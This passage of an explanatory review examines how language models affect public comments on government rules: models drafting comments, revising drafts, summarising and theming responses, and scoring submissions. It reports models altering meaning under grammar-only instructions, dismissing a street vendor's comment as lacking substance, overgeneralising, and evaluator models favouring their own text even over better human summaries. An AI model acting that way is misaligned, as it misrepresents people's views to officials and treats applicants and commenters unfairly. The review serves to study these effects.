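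## Experiments on the writing side: do model-assisted submissions make the same arguments?

The mathematical models of shared evaluators mostly take the submissions as given. To test how language models change submissions, experiments can give people and language models the same task and compare what they write. The comparison closest to a government office's work uses real proposed rules.

### Model comments on real rules

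Spangher and colleagues built DOCKET, a dataset of 42.3 million public comments from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. The Federal Communications Commission accounts for 30.6 million of the comments, which the researchers have not yet matched to the provisions of particular rules. Their much smaller test of language models, DOCKETBench, covers 558 rulemakings with 13,824 comments. It excludes very short and very long rules and those with almost no relevant comments.

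To compare comments, the researchers first split each one into claims, each making one point about one provision. The comment from the resident beside the foundry might yield two claims, that quarterly tests would miss the Tuesday nights and that the EPA should keep monthly tests. The researchers then gave five models from OpenAI and Meta (all since superseded) the provisions of each proposed rule and asked what comments the public was likely to submit. For each claim a model wrote, a program found up to three human claims on the same rulemaking whose embeddings were most similar. GPT-4o mini labelled each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing", and only "same" counted as a match. A person labelled 52 of the pairs without seeing GPT-4o mini's answers and agreed with it on about 87% of them.

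The table shows the results when the models had no further help. The last two columns measure agreement with the positions of government bodies and labour unions that commented.

| Model | Model claims that a person also made | Human claims that the model also made | Agreement with government | Agreement with labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 68% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 65% | 48% |
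| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 66% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | 68% | 46% |

Most of the model claims that matched no human claim were on a topic that people had raised but made a point that nobody had made. Some of those points may have been good. The results also don't show how often one commenter's claims match another's, and a person commenting on a rule that drew few comments will often make a point nobody else makes. This makes it hard to say how low the models' 18–30% is.

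The kinds of claims are more informative. The models commented on 78–99% of the provisions in a typical rulemaking, while the human commenters together addressed 46% and concentrated on a few. Appeals to values such as fairness or public health made up 26.6% of human claims and 4.5% of GPT-5 mini's, and arguments from experience almost disappeared. The procedural claims described earlier took their place. A model given only the text of the rule can object that a deadline is unclear, but it has no information about day-to-day work at a particular foundry.

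DOCKETBench therefore measures how much unaided models' comments differ from the public's, not how similar model-assisted comments are to each other. The models had to predict other people's comments, whereas a petitioner who asks for a draft usually supplies a position and perhaps some facts. A match can also hide a loss of detail. If the model wrote that infrequent tests might miss short-lived emissions, the judge could reasonably count this as the same point as the resident's, even though it omits the furnace and the dates. People may also have used models to write some of the "human" comments, since Spangher and colleagues did not filter these out.

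### Whose side the models took

Spangher and colleagues calculated agreement using only the pairs in which a model and a commenter made the same point or opposite points. The score is the share of those pairs that made the same point. If a model made the same point as a union in 38 pairs and the opposite point in 62, its agreement with labour was 38%. A score of 68% for government doesn't mean that the model reproduced 68% of what government bodies wrote. The calculation excludes between two-thirds and four-fifths of the models' claims, because they neither repeated nor opposed a human claim.

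Most of the models agreed least with labour unions, and the gap was smallest for GPT-5. The labour scores are based on only 170 to 374 pairs per model. The "opposing" label is also unreliable, since four other judge models gave the same label only 18–33% of the time, usually choosing "related" instead. Two of those judges still found the least agreement with labour when Spangher and colleagues reran the whole analysis, so the ordering of the groups looks more reliable than the percentages.

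Subject matter explains part of the gap. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and the models tended to oppose safety arguments whoever made them. Adjusting for this closes about half the gap. Much of the rest may not be specific to models, because other commenters disagree with unions too. Spangher and colleagues ran a similar test on human claims from other rulemakings, which agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23–36% of the time. They conclude in an appendix that the models "take the median commenter's side", which is a milder finding than a bias against unions.

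It could still matter to a union member who asks a chatbot for a draft without saying what she thinks. The draft would probably take a position near the middle of the debate, away from her union's. Models also hedged more on union claims, arguing both for and against 33% of those they engaged with, compared with 17% of everyone else's.

### What personas and extra facts changed

One possible remedy is to tell the model whose comment to write. Spangher and colleagues ran each model seven times per rulemaking, as a company, a union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a government agency, a law firm and an individual, and pooled the results. GPT-5's coverage of the human claims rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, but it also wrote 92,485 claims instead of 29,183, and the share that matched a human claim barely changed.

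The personas changed the models' positions. GPT-5 agreed with labour in 76% of the relevant pairs when it wrote as a government agency and in 51% when it wrote as an individual, so its stance is easy to shift, though not always in the expected direction. But giving a model a group's persona did little to make it produce that group's actual arguments. Claims written in a group's persona matched the group's real claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and matched other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often as expected by chance.

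Facts from comments on other rules helped GPT-5 more than personas did. With these facts, 69% of the provisions it chose were ones that people cared about, up from 47%, but its comments covered 28.6% of the human claims, down from 37.8%.

A side experiment on legal citations shows why instructing a model is a poor substitute for giving it information. Human claims cited a statute 15.9% of the time, and unaided model claims did so 1.0% of the time. Telling the model to ground its comments in law raised the figure to 85.8%, but Spangher and colleagues think many of those citations were invented. When the model was given real facts, it cited statutes 26.4% of the time. This is fairly encouraging for petitioners, who often have the facts the model lacks.

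### People writing comments with a model

Arsenault and Kreps ran a survey experiment in which one group of participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal with a language model and another group wrote them unaided. Reviewers rated the model-assisted comments higher, but no educational group benefited disproportionately. Education, rather than help from a model, remained the strongest predictor of how well participants understood the policy.

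An equal gain for everybody leaves the gap in average quality where it was. It can still change who gets a hearing, if readers take a comment seriously only once it reaches a certain standard. Suppose comments need a score of 6, less-educated writers average 5 and more-educated writers average 7, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then 16% of the first group and 84% of the second pass. If a model adds one point to every comment, 50% and 98% pass. The first group has gained 34 percentage points and the second 14, simply because more of the first group were just below the line. (The numbers are invented, but Arsenault and Kreps make the same argument in words.)

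This depends on the standard staying the same. An agency with no quota of significant comments can keep it fixed, but a busy office that reads only the best few hundred will in effect raise it. Quality ratings also can't show whether the comments made the same arguments, since ten participants could have received high marks for the same well-written point about costs.

### How alike are the answers to one request?

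In the best-known experiment on sameness, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as asking for a slogan or a metaphor. The experiment did not involve institutions. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and report 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

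Randomly paired answers to different requests had similarity scores of 0.1–0.2, but any two texts on the same subject will score higher, and Jiang and colleagues say that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from the original responses by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and one calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Among the original paper's same-request pairs, 61% scored above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. So there is some real convergence, with roughly two or three times as many very similar pairs as different ideas would produce, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same question.

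Jiang and colleagues' most famous example is the request for a metaphor about time, which produced two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had another model record what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In the older responses the river reached 90.2%. The newer answers don't fall neatly into two groups, but they still vary little. At 80.5%, two people who asked separately would both get a river about 65% of the time (0.805²). Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

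Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. The metaphor of time as a river goes back to Heraclitus, and human writers might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether better prompts help. Asking the model for startling imagery without clichés, or telling it to avoid whatever most models would write, cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and far more answers could not be sorted. A petitioner who asks for "something original" may therefore get fresher phrasing without a new argument.

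The experiment has limited implications for petitioners because a request for a metaphor contains no facts. It resembles the case of the forty residents with no argument of their own, who could well end up with the same few arguments even if they use different chatbots. But if each resident types in what they have seen, the model receives forty different requests. Their letters may share an opening, a structure and half their vocabulary, and score as very similar, even though one is about dust on Wednesdays and another is about a smell that starts at four in the morning.

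### What a model does to a person's own draft

Earlier co-writing experiments mostly looked at creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported that generative AI made individual pieces more creative but less diverse as a group. Writers who took part in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found that model-written text needed more edits than human text, and that the same kinds of edits recurred more often. Models have changed since then, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined a different question, whether the finished text keeps its writer's meaning.

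In one experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were randomly chosen to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 formed a control group with no model. Among the 55, 28 had the model write little or none of the text, and their essays resembled the control group's. The other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also cited more statistics and expert opinion. They felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

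That 68.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because access to a model was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. Suppose 30 of every 100 people have no firm view and would write a neutral essay with or without help. If all 30 use the model heavily, and so do 30 of the other 70, half of the heavy users' essays are neutral, compared with 30% in the control group. That is a 67% increase, none of it caused by the model. The example is extreme, since it leaves no neutral essays among the light users, but some selection of this kind seems likely. The random assignment instead supports comparing all 55 people with access to all 45 without.

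Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment avoids the problem. They took 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received an expert's feedback and revised the essay by hand. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, to compare each model's revision with the student's own. The models' instructions ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

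The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, whereas the students' small changes went in various directions. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns and used 40–87% more adjectives. The common shift in embeddings doesn't prove that the arguments changed in the same way, because it could come from formality alone, as the letters about the foundry illustrated.

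Individual edits can also change the meaning. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, instructed to fix grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which kept the conclusion but reversed the reason for it. In a public comment, a sentence like that could lead to the writer being recorded as holding the opposite view.

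Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions, but they support this with examples rather than a rate. The students also didn't get to see the models' edits and reject the bad ones, as a careful petitioner would. The expert feedback may have prompted some of the larger changes, but it can't explain them all, because the shift in emotional tone was even greater when the models worked without it.

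The missing pronouns may be the most worrying result for someone with a complaint. If "I photographed my windowsill on eleven Wednesdays" becomes "photographic documentation indicates recurring deposition", the reader can no longer tell that the writer witnessed the problem. The experiments also suggest that it is fairly safe to use a model for information or advice and write the text oneself. People who did this produced essays much like those of people who had no model.

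### The access argument

All these comparisons include only people who write something. Many of the people a rule affects write nothing, or sign a campaign's form letter, because the proposal is long and technical and they doubt that anyone will read what they send. Without a chatbot's standard prose, they would submit no comment of their own. If a chatbot gets the resident beside the foundry to report what happens on Tuesday nights, the agency learns something even if her letter is bland.

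This means that similarity can rise while the record gets richer. Suppose ten residents write by hand, each reporting a different fact, and their letters have an average similarity of 0.5. Thirty more join in with the help of a chatbot. Their letters score 0.8 against one another and 0.5 against the handwritten ones. The forty letters make 780 pairs, of which 435 are between two chatbot letters, so the average is now

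(345 × 0.5 + 435 × 0.8) / 780 = 0.67

By this measure the comments have become more alike. But even if only half the newcomers report a new fact, the agency has 25 facts instead of 10. A study comparing the average letter before and after chatbots would find that letters had become more similar but miss the additional facts.

Standard prose may even help individual commenters. In DOCKET, 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority and 63% of industry's were mainly about costs, and agencies must defend their rules in those terms. Individuals' comments were spread across many topics, including pollution and fairness. Spangher and colleagues relate this to an older worry that well-resourced groups dominate rulemaking because they write in the language officials have to answer. A model that turns "the dust is worst after Tuesday" into a point about how often to test gives a resident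 some of the help that companies get from their lawyers.

The effort can be worthwhile, because agencies do use what commenters tell them. In a sample of 1,000 comments that Spangher and colleagues had matched to final rules, the agency had apparently adopted a commenter's wording in 10.8% of the cases where it changed a provision and 26% of those where it added one. One proposed rule would have made airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded. A commenter argued that passengers mainly needed to know when a wheelchair had *not* been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair has been loaded and whether it was too big to fit. An agency needs to receive a point like that only once, and the style of the comment doesn't matter.

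The evidence for the argument is still indirect. Everyone in Arsenault and Kreps's experiment had agreed to write a comment, so the experiment can't show whether models bring in people who would have stayed silent. Arsenault and Kreps also warn that groups which already comment a lot may be better placed to use the models. A trade association, for example, can use one to comment quickly on every provision in a rule.

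The resident doesn't need to understand the whole rule to know what lands on her windowsill, which is the best defense of the access argument against the finding that models don't improve comprehension. But she does need to know which of her facts matter. The Tuesday nights are important only because the rule would cut testing to four days a year. If neither she nor the chatbot connects the two, she may send a well-written letter about dust that leaves out the Tuesday nights. A drafting tool would help her more by asking when the dust appears before it writes anything than by improving her prose.

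## Experiments on the reading side: what model summaries keep and drop

Even if the resident's letter connects the Tuesday nights to the testing schedule, the official who decides may see only a summary of the letter. When a model splits, sorts and condenses a comment and then drafts the reply, each step works from the previous step's output, so a later step can't recover what an earlier one dropped.

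Take another invented comment on the foundry rule, this time from the owner of a small foundry:

> I support testing four times a year, provided one test is in January. Our filters clog in freezing weather, and last January's dust reading was double July's. I object to publishing results by address, because thieves use such lists to find scrap metal.

The comment contains a condition, a local fact and an objection that nobody else has raised. All three could disappear.

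| Step | What the model produces | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Supports testing four times a year" and "Wants a January test", as separate items | The condition, since the support no longer depends on the January test |
| Sorting | The two items under "supports the rule" and "scheduling", and the thieves under "other" | The objection, unless somebody reads "other" |
| Condensing | "Small foundries support the change and ask for seasonal scheduling" | The clogged filters and the doubled reading |
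| Replying | "The agency agrees that operators may choose when to test" | The January test itself |

Each line is a plausible reading of the previous one, but the reply lets every foundry avoid testing in the month the owner was worried about.

### The same comment from two occupations

A summary may also depend on who signed the comment. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, took 182 real comments on two federal rulemakings, one at the Department of the Interior and one at the EPA. They removed anything that identified the writer, then introduced each comment with an invented name and occupation and signed it with the name. They used 16 names that suggested different combinations of race and gender, and paired each with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor, to make 32 identities. Eight models from OpenAI,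 Google, Anthropic and Meta summarised each comment under every identity and with no name. They also summarised versions with spelling and grammar errors, for a total of over 106,000 summaries.

A program then measured each summary's length, tone, reading level and embedding similarity to the original comment. Only occupation made a consistent difference. Summaries of comments signed by a street vendor were about 1% less similar to the original than summaries of the same comments signed by a financial analyst, and their language was 0.7 school grades simpler. Their tone was about 3% more positive, though the tone scores were less reliable than the other measurements. The street vendor summaries were also slightly shorter, but the evidence for that was weak.

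The gap in similarity appeared in all eight models, in both rulemakings and under three differently worded instructions. It was largest for Anthropic's Claude models, at roughly 1.3%, and smallest for Google's Gemini models, at roughly 0.9%. Changing supplier would therefore remove less than a third of the gap. Some of the difference between suppliers may be noise, because one Gemini model gave the least consistent measurements.

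Gender had no detectable effect. Race seemed to affect tone and length in some tests, but the result depended on which names were used. Three of the four Asian names changed the summaries much more than average, while the fourth, Hung Nguyen, was close to average. With only two names for each combination of race and gender, the study could have been too small to detect a real racial pattern.

The added errors, about two per 100 words, made almost no difference either. Comments with stronger content and clearer organisation did get more faithful summaries. An exploratory analysis suggested that the occupation gap was widest for the weakest comments, so a street vendor with a poorly argued letter may lose the most.

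An average fall of 1% in similarity to the original could mean that every summary changed by a word or two, or that one in fifty lost half its similarity. Kim and colleagues found mostly slight changes of phrasing, but also some extreme cases. One model summarised an EPA comment in detail when it carried no name, but wrote "No further substantive feedback was provided" when a street vendor had signed it. An official who read that sentence would have no reason to open the comment.

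Some of the measured gap could come from the labels themselves. If a summary repeats the occupation, the words "street vendor" may pull its embedding further from a comment on environmental law than "financial analyst" does, even when the summary keeps every argument. The reading score has the same weakness. Its formula multiplies the average number of syllables per word by 11.8, and "financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". In a 50-word summary, that alone makes a difference of

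11.8 × 3 / 50 = 0.7 grades

Deleting the occupation from the summaries before scoring them would remove this effect. Better still, people could check which arguments survived.

The experiment used general-purpose models with a minimal instruction, "Summarize this public comment". Agencies' own systems may do better or worse, and they may chain several steps in which small differences add up. The two occupations are far apart in prestige, so the results don't show how models summarize comments from a nurse or an electrician. An agency could avoid the problem by removing names and occupations before the model sees the comment, but this would also remove evidence, since the foundry owner's occupation explains how the owner knows about the filters.

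### What consultation tools leave off the list

Two tools for analysing UK government consultations have had larger tests on real responses. Consult comes from the government's Incubator for AI, and CAT from the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute. Both use language models to list the themes in the responses, let officials edit the list, and then label each response with its themes. Officials see how often each theme occurs and can still read the original responses.

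In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers prepared test questions and live consultations.

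All three use a score called F1, which combines the share of the human coder's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the coder accepted. If the coder marks themes A and C and the tool marks only A, the shares are 0.5 and 1. F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

Identical labels score 1.

| Test | How people coded the responses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
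| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.82 |
| CAT, 11 test questions | Worked without seeing the tool's labels | 0.75 |
| CAT, 7 live questions | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.93 |

CAT's two scores suggest that people who start from a tool's labels tend to keep them. The lists of themes showed the same pattern, as CAT found 75% of the themes that people had identified independently but 90% of those on lists that officials drew up after seeing its suggestions. The questions also differed, and the department had improved CAT during the live trials, so starting from CAT's output may not explain the whole difference.

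The test's design weakens one of the main claims for Consult. Incubator for AI found that Consult's labels were closer to a reviewer's (0.82) than two reviewers' labels were to each other (0.71). Because the reviewers were editing Consult's labels, that result was likely even if the labels were mediocre. A single reviewer left the labels unchanged for 73% of responses. If two reviewers did the same but chose independently which responses to change, both would leave the labels unchanged for only 53% of responses (0.73²), and they could match on the rest only by making the same change. In the test, pairs of reviewers matched on 65% of responses.

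There is better evidence that these tools get the broad picture right. In the benefits test, correcting the labels moved the average theme by only half a place in the ranking. Consult also did about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability. The Department for Transport found no systematic difference between demographic groups either, and CAT's prompts leave out demographic details. This is compatible with the street vendor result, since a model can respond to an occupation only if its input includes one.

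The list of themes poses a greater risk to a petitioner with an unusual point. In the Scottish test, "Other" marked reasons that the list didn't cover, and "No Reason Given" marked responses without a clear reason. Consult used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In 32% of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means Consult had recorded people who gave a reason as having given none.

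Some of those corrections were doubtful, because reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative responses or when they had forgotten an existing theme. They later noticed that Consult had included many of the missing reasons in a longer list, then dropped them when it condensed that list.

In the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above". Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, which seems fair, but 4.5% is still more than 3,000 of the 70,738 responses in that part of the test. The ranking check also left out any theme that appeared in under 5% of responses. Leaving out rare themes makes sense for a department that wants to know which views are most common. It is less suitable for a US agency that must answer significant comments, because a point can be significant even when only one person makes it.

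CAT is designed to catch such points by listing rare themes separately as "golden insights". In the live trials, it supplied 90% of the rare themes on the officials' final lists, but the officials had seen its suggestions first. They also read a random sample of responses to look for anything missing. In its worked example, the department recommends reading 120 responses out of 5,000, which is enough to find themes that occur in at least 5% of responses. A point that only one person makes has a 2.4% chance of being in the sample.

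### Minority views and overgeneralised claims

Prose summaries also favour common views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarised Americans' written opinions on ten public questions. The researchers collected 4,500 human judgements of summaries and used them to train a small model to score the rest. For two questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, they gathered 1,000 opinions each and asked the writers whether their view differed from most people's.

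The summaries represented these self-described minorities less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs, equivalent to roughly 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale, and about 0.02 for AI. Opinions that a program had picked out as unusual also scored lower, by 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001–0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

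Surprisingly, there was little overlap between people who felt they were in a minority and people whose views were rare. Those who felt they were in a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. Those with rare views, such as the person who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, often didn't realise their views were unusual. A petitioner can apparently lose out by sounding unsure as well as by saying something new.

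Summaries improved as the models were given more opinions, up to about 100 opinions, and then quality levelled off. The scores are rough, because the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. The study also compares models with one another but not with human summarisers, who would have to favour common views to some extent to fit 1,000 opinions on a page.

A summary can also keep a point but broaden it. "The drug helped the 40 patients in our trial" might become "the drug helps patients". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models overgeneralised even when prompted for accuracy. Three models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 26–73% of cases.

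Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries with human ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations. The difference in how often models and people made them is smaller than that. If people overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, for example, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The models' odds would be 4.85 times that, or 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries and is 2.7 times as often. That is still a big difference, although newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

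None of these studies tested summaries of public comments for overgeneralisation, but it could easily hurt the foundry owner. If a summary shortens "Our filters clog in freezing weather" to "Filters clog in freezing weather", it replaces a fact about one site with a general claim, which the agency can reject by pointing to filters that don't clog.

### How consistent people are

Human coders often disagree too. In an earlier test of Consult that Makinson and colleagues mention, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for 62% of responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a press release about a review of the water industry, reports that two groups of experts agreed 55% of the time. It adds that Consult agreed with "one or both of the groups" almost 83% of the time, but matching either of two groups is much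 easier than matching one. A tool that matched each group 60% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups, and 0.74 between the groups.

Simple agreement rates can make coders look more consistent than they are. Suppose there are 20 themes and two coders each mark two of them. If they choose completely different themes, they still agree on the 16 that neither marked, an agreement rate of 80%. A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when coders agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly.

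Across ten questions in the Department for Transport evaluation, eight of them coded by crowd workers, people had a kappa of 0.52 with one another and 0.56 with CAT. Two of the department's own researchers coded one question and agreed more with each other (0.77) than with CAT (0.60), though on only 50 responses. In a survey of Kharkiv residents, researchers agreed less with each other (0.75) than with CAT (0.92), but they were correcting CAT's labels. Whether a tool is as consistent as a person therefore depends on how well trained the person is.

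*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) offers some encouraging US evidence. A model decided which specific requirements in EPA rules each comment addressed. In a sample of 100 cases, kappa between the model and human readers who had not seen its answers was 0.82 for this task and about 0.70 for whether the commenter supported or opposed the requirement.

Finding the text in a public comment can be a bigger problem than interpreting it. Of 786,197 comments that Fan and Yao collected from EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022, 56.8% consisted only of an attachment. A tool that reads only the text box on the website would miss all of these. Software extracted text from 92% of a sample of 1,769 attachments, so it can recover most of this material.

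At high volume, people miss things because they don't read everything. The Department for Transport's guidance on manual analysis suggests building the list of themes from 100–200 responses, and analysts read only a sample of the responses to some large government consultations. People also get tired, and one official whom Erickson interviewed described being "worn down after 1.3 million comments". Reviewers in the benefits test took a median of 19 seconds to check a response, and most responses were short. At that speed, one person would need nearly 6,900 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to check 1.3 million comments.

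At that scale, it is fair to compare a model that reads every comment imperfectly with people who read some of them well. None of these studies measured how consistently US officials code comments or how many relevant facts they overlook. The human baseline for notice and comment comes mostly from British consultations and crowd workers.

### The missing comparison

These studies also did not test whether the same summariser keeps the same details from human-written and model-written submissions based on the same facts. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport, in which models extracted themes much more successfully from model-generated responses than from human-written ones. But the generated responses may simply have been easier to analyse.

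Models might summarise a chatbot's tidy draft more faithfully than a rambling letter, since well-organised comments got more faithful summaries in the street vendor experiment. But the draft may have less to preserve, because arguments from experience almost vanished from the comments that Spangher and colleagues had models write.

A proper test would start with people who have something to report. Each would write one letter unaided and one with a chatbot, and both a model and a person would summarise each letter, covering all four combinations. The researchers would need to count the facts the writer started with, not just those in the letter. Suppose a resident has ten relevant facts. Her unaided letter includes all ten, and the summary keeps four. The chatbot's draft includes only four, and the summary keeps them all. The official learns four facts either way, even though the summariser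 kept 40% of the facts in the first letter and 100% of those in the second.

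## Experiments that pair writer models with evaluator models

Even if a summary keeps every fact, a model that scores or ranks submissions may favour one way of writing over another. Researchers test for this by having writer models describe the same people or products and *evaluator models* score the descriptions or choose between them.

These experiments look for two effects that are easy to confuse. The first is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text from another source. The second is a preference for text written by any model. If self-preference is the main problem, applicants gain by using the same chatbot as the office. If the general preference matters more, almost any chatbot will help, and people who write without one are at a disadvantage.

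### Where the claim comes from

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model was then shown its own summary of an article alongside one by a person or another model, and chose the one it judged better. In a separate test, each model had to pick out the summary it had written. GPT-4 did this correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

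The evidence of self-preference was that when two models compared their summaries, the rates at which each favoured its own added up to more than 100%. Two judges with the same standards would produce rates that add up to 100%. If GPT-4 favoured its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 65% of the time, for example, and GPT-3.5 favoured its own 55% of the time, the extra 20 points would mean that at least one of them leaned towards its own work. This could happen without self-recognition, though, because a model that rates a certain style highly will probably write in that style too.

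Panickssery and colleagues then trained the models to change how well they recognised their own text. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, though the researchers accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

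A chatbot's name can change a model's judgement even when the writing stays the same. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate a job candidate who praised one chatbot and dismissed another. When the instructions told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised ChatGPT 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When they told it that it was Gemini, the order reversed, to 5.05 and 5.12. Few applicants mention a chatbot by name, so this effect probably matters less to them than writing style does.

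In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of model-written against human-written text. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people, and had models write competing versions. They then asked models which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. A small group of people made the same choices without knowing which texts were model-written. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item with the model-written text.

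| Item | Writer model | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The last column shows people's choices because GPT-4 might simply write better descriptions. If it did, people should choose them as often as models do, but for products they clearly chose them less often. The human sample was only 13 research assistants, with six people for each type of item, so the gaps for papers and films are weak evidence.

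Critics also questioned the human-written texts used for comparison. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that academics put a lot of work into their abstracts. That makes the human texts a reasonable comparison, at least for product descriptions and abstracts.

Some of the models had a strong habit of choosing whichever option came first, which may have hidden part of the effect. Suppose a model automatically takes the first option in 60% of trials and chooses the model-written text in 80% of the rest. If the researchers show each pair in both orders, the model-written text wins

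0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62

or 62% of the time, although the model chose it 80% of the time when it made a real comparison.

In this experiment, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable tendency for evaluator models to favour their own text over other models' text. The evaluators appear to have favoured model-written text in general, so "self-preference" would be the wrong label.

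### Résumés and matching chatbots

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied the question in job applications in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 real résumés from before chatbots were common, removed the opening summary from each and had models write a replacement based on the rest of the résumé. An evaluator model then chose the stronger of two summaries, the applicant's and the one it had written itself. It saw only these summaries, not the work history or a job description.

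After adjusting for quality, the five larger models showed a self-preference of 67–82 percentage points. This is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the applicant's. GPT-4o, with a gap of 82 points, chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. The smaller models had smaller gaps, at 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B.

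Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. For the first, which was statistical, they measured each summary's length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, then estimated how strong the preference would be between two summaries that matched on all of these. These measures don't capture whether a summary highlights the achievement an employer would care about, so the estimate may still reflect some differences in quality.

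For the second control, eighteen people each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the applicants', even when the human judges thought the applicant's was better. This is the more persuasive result, though only three people judged each combination of sources.

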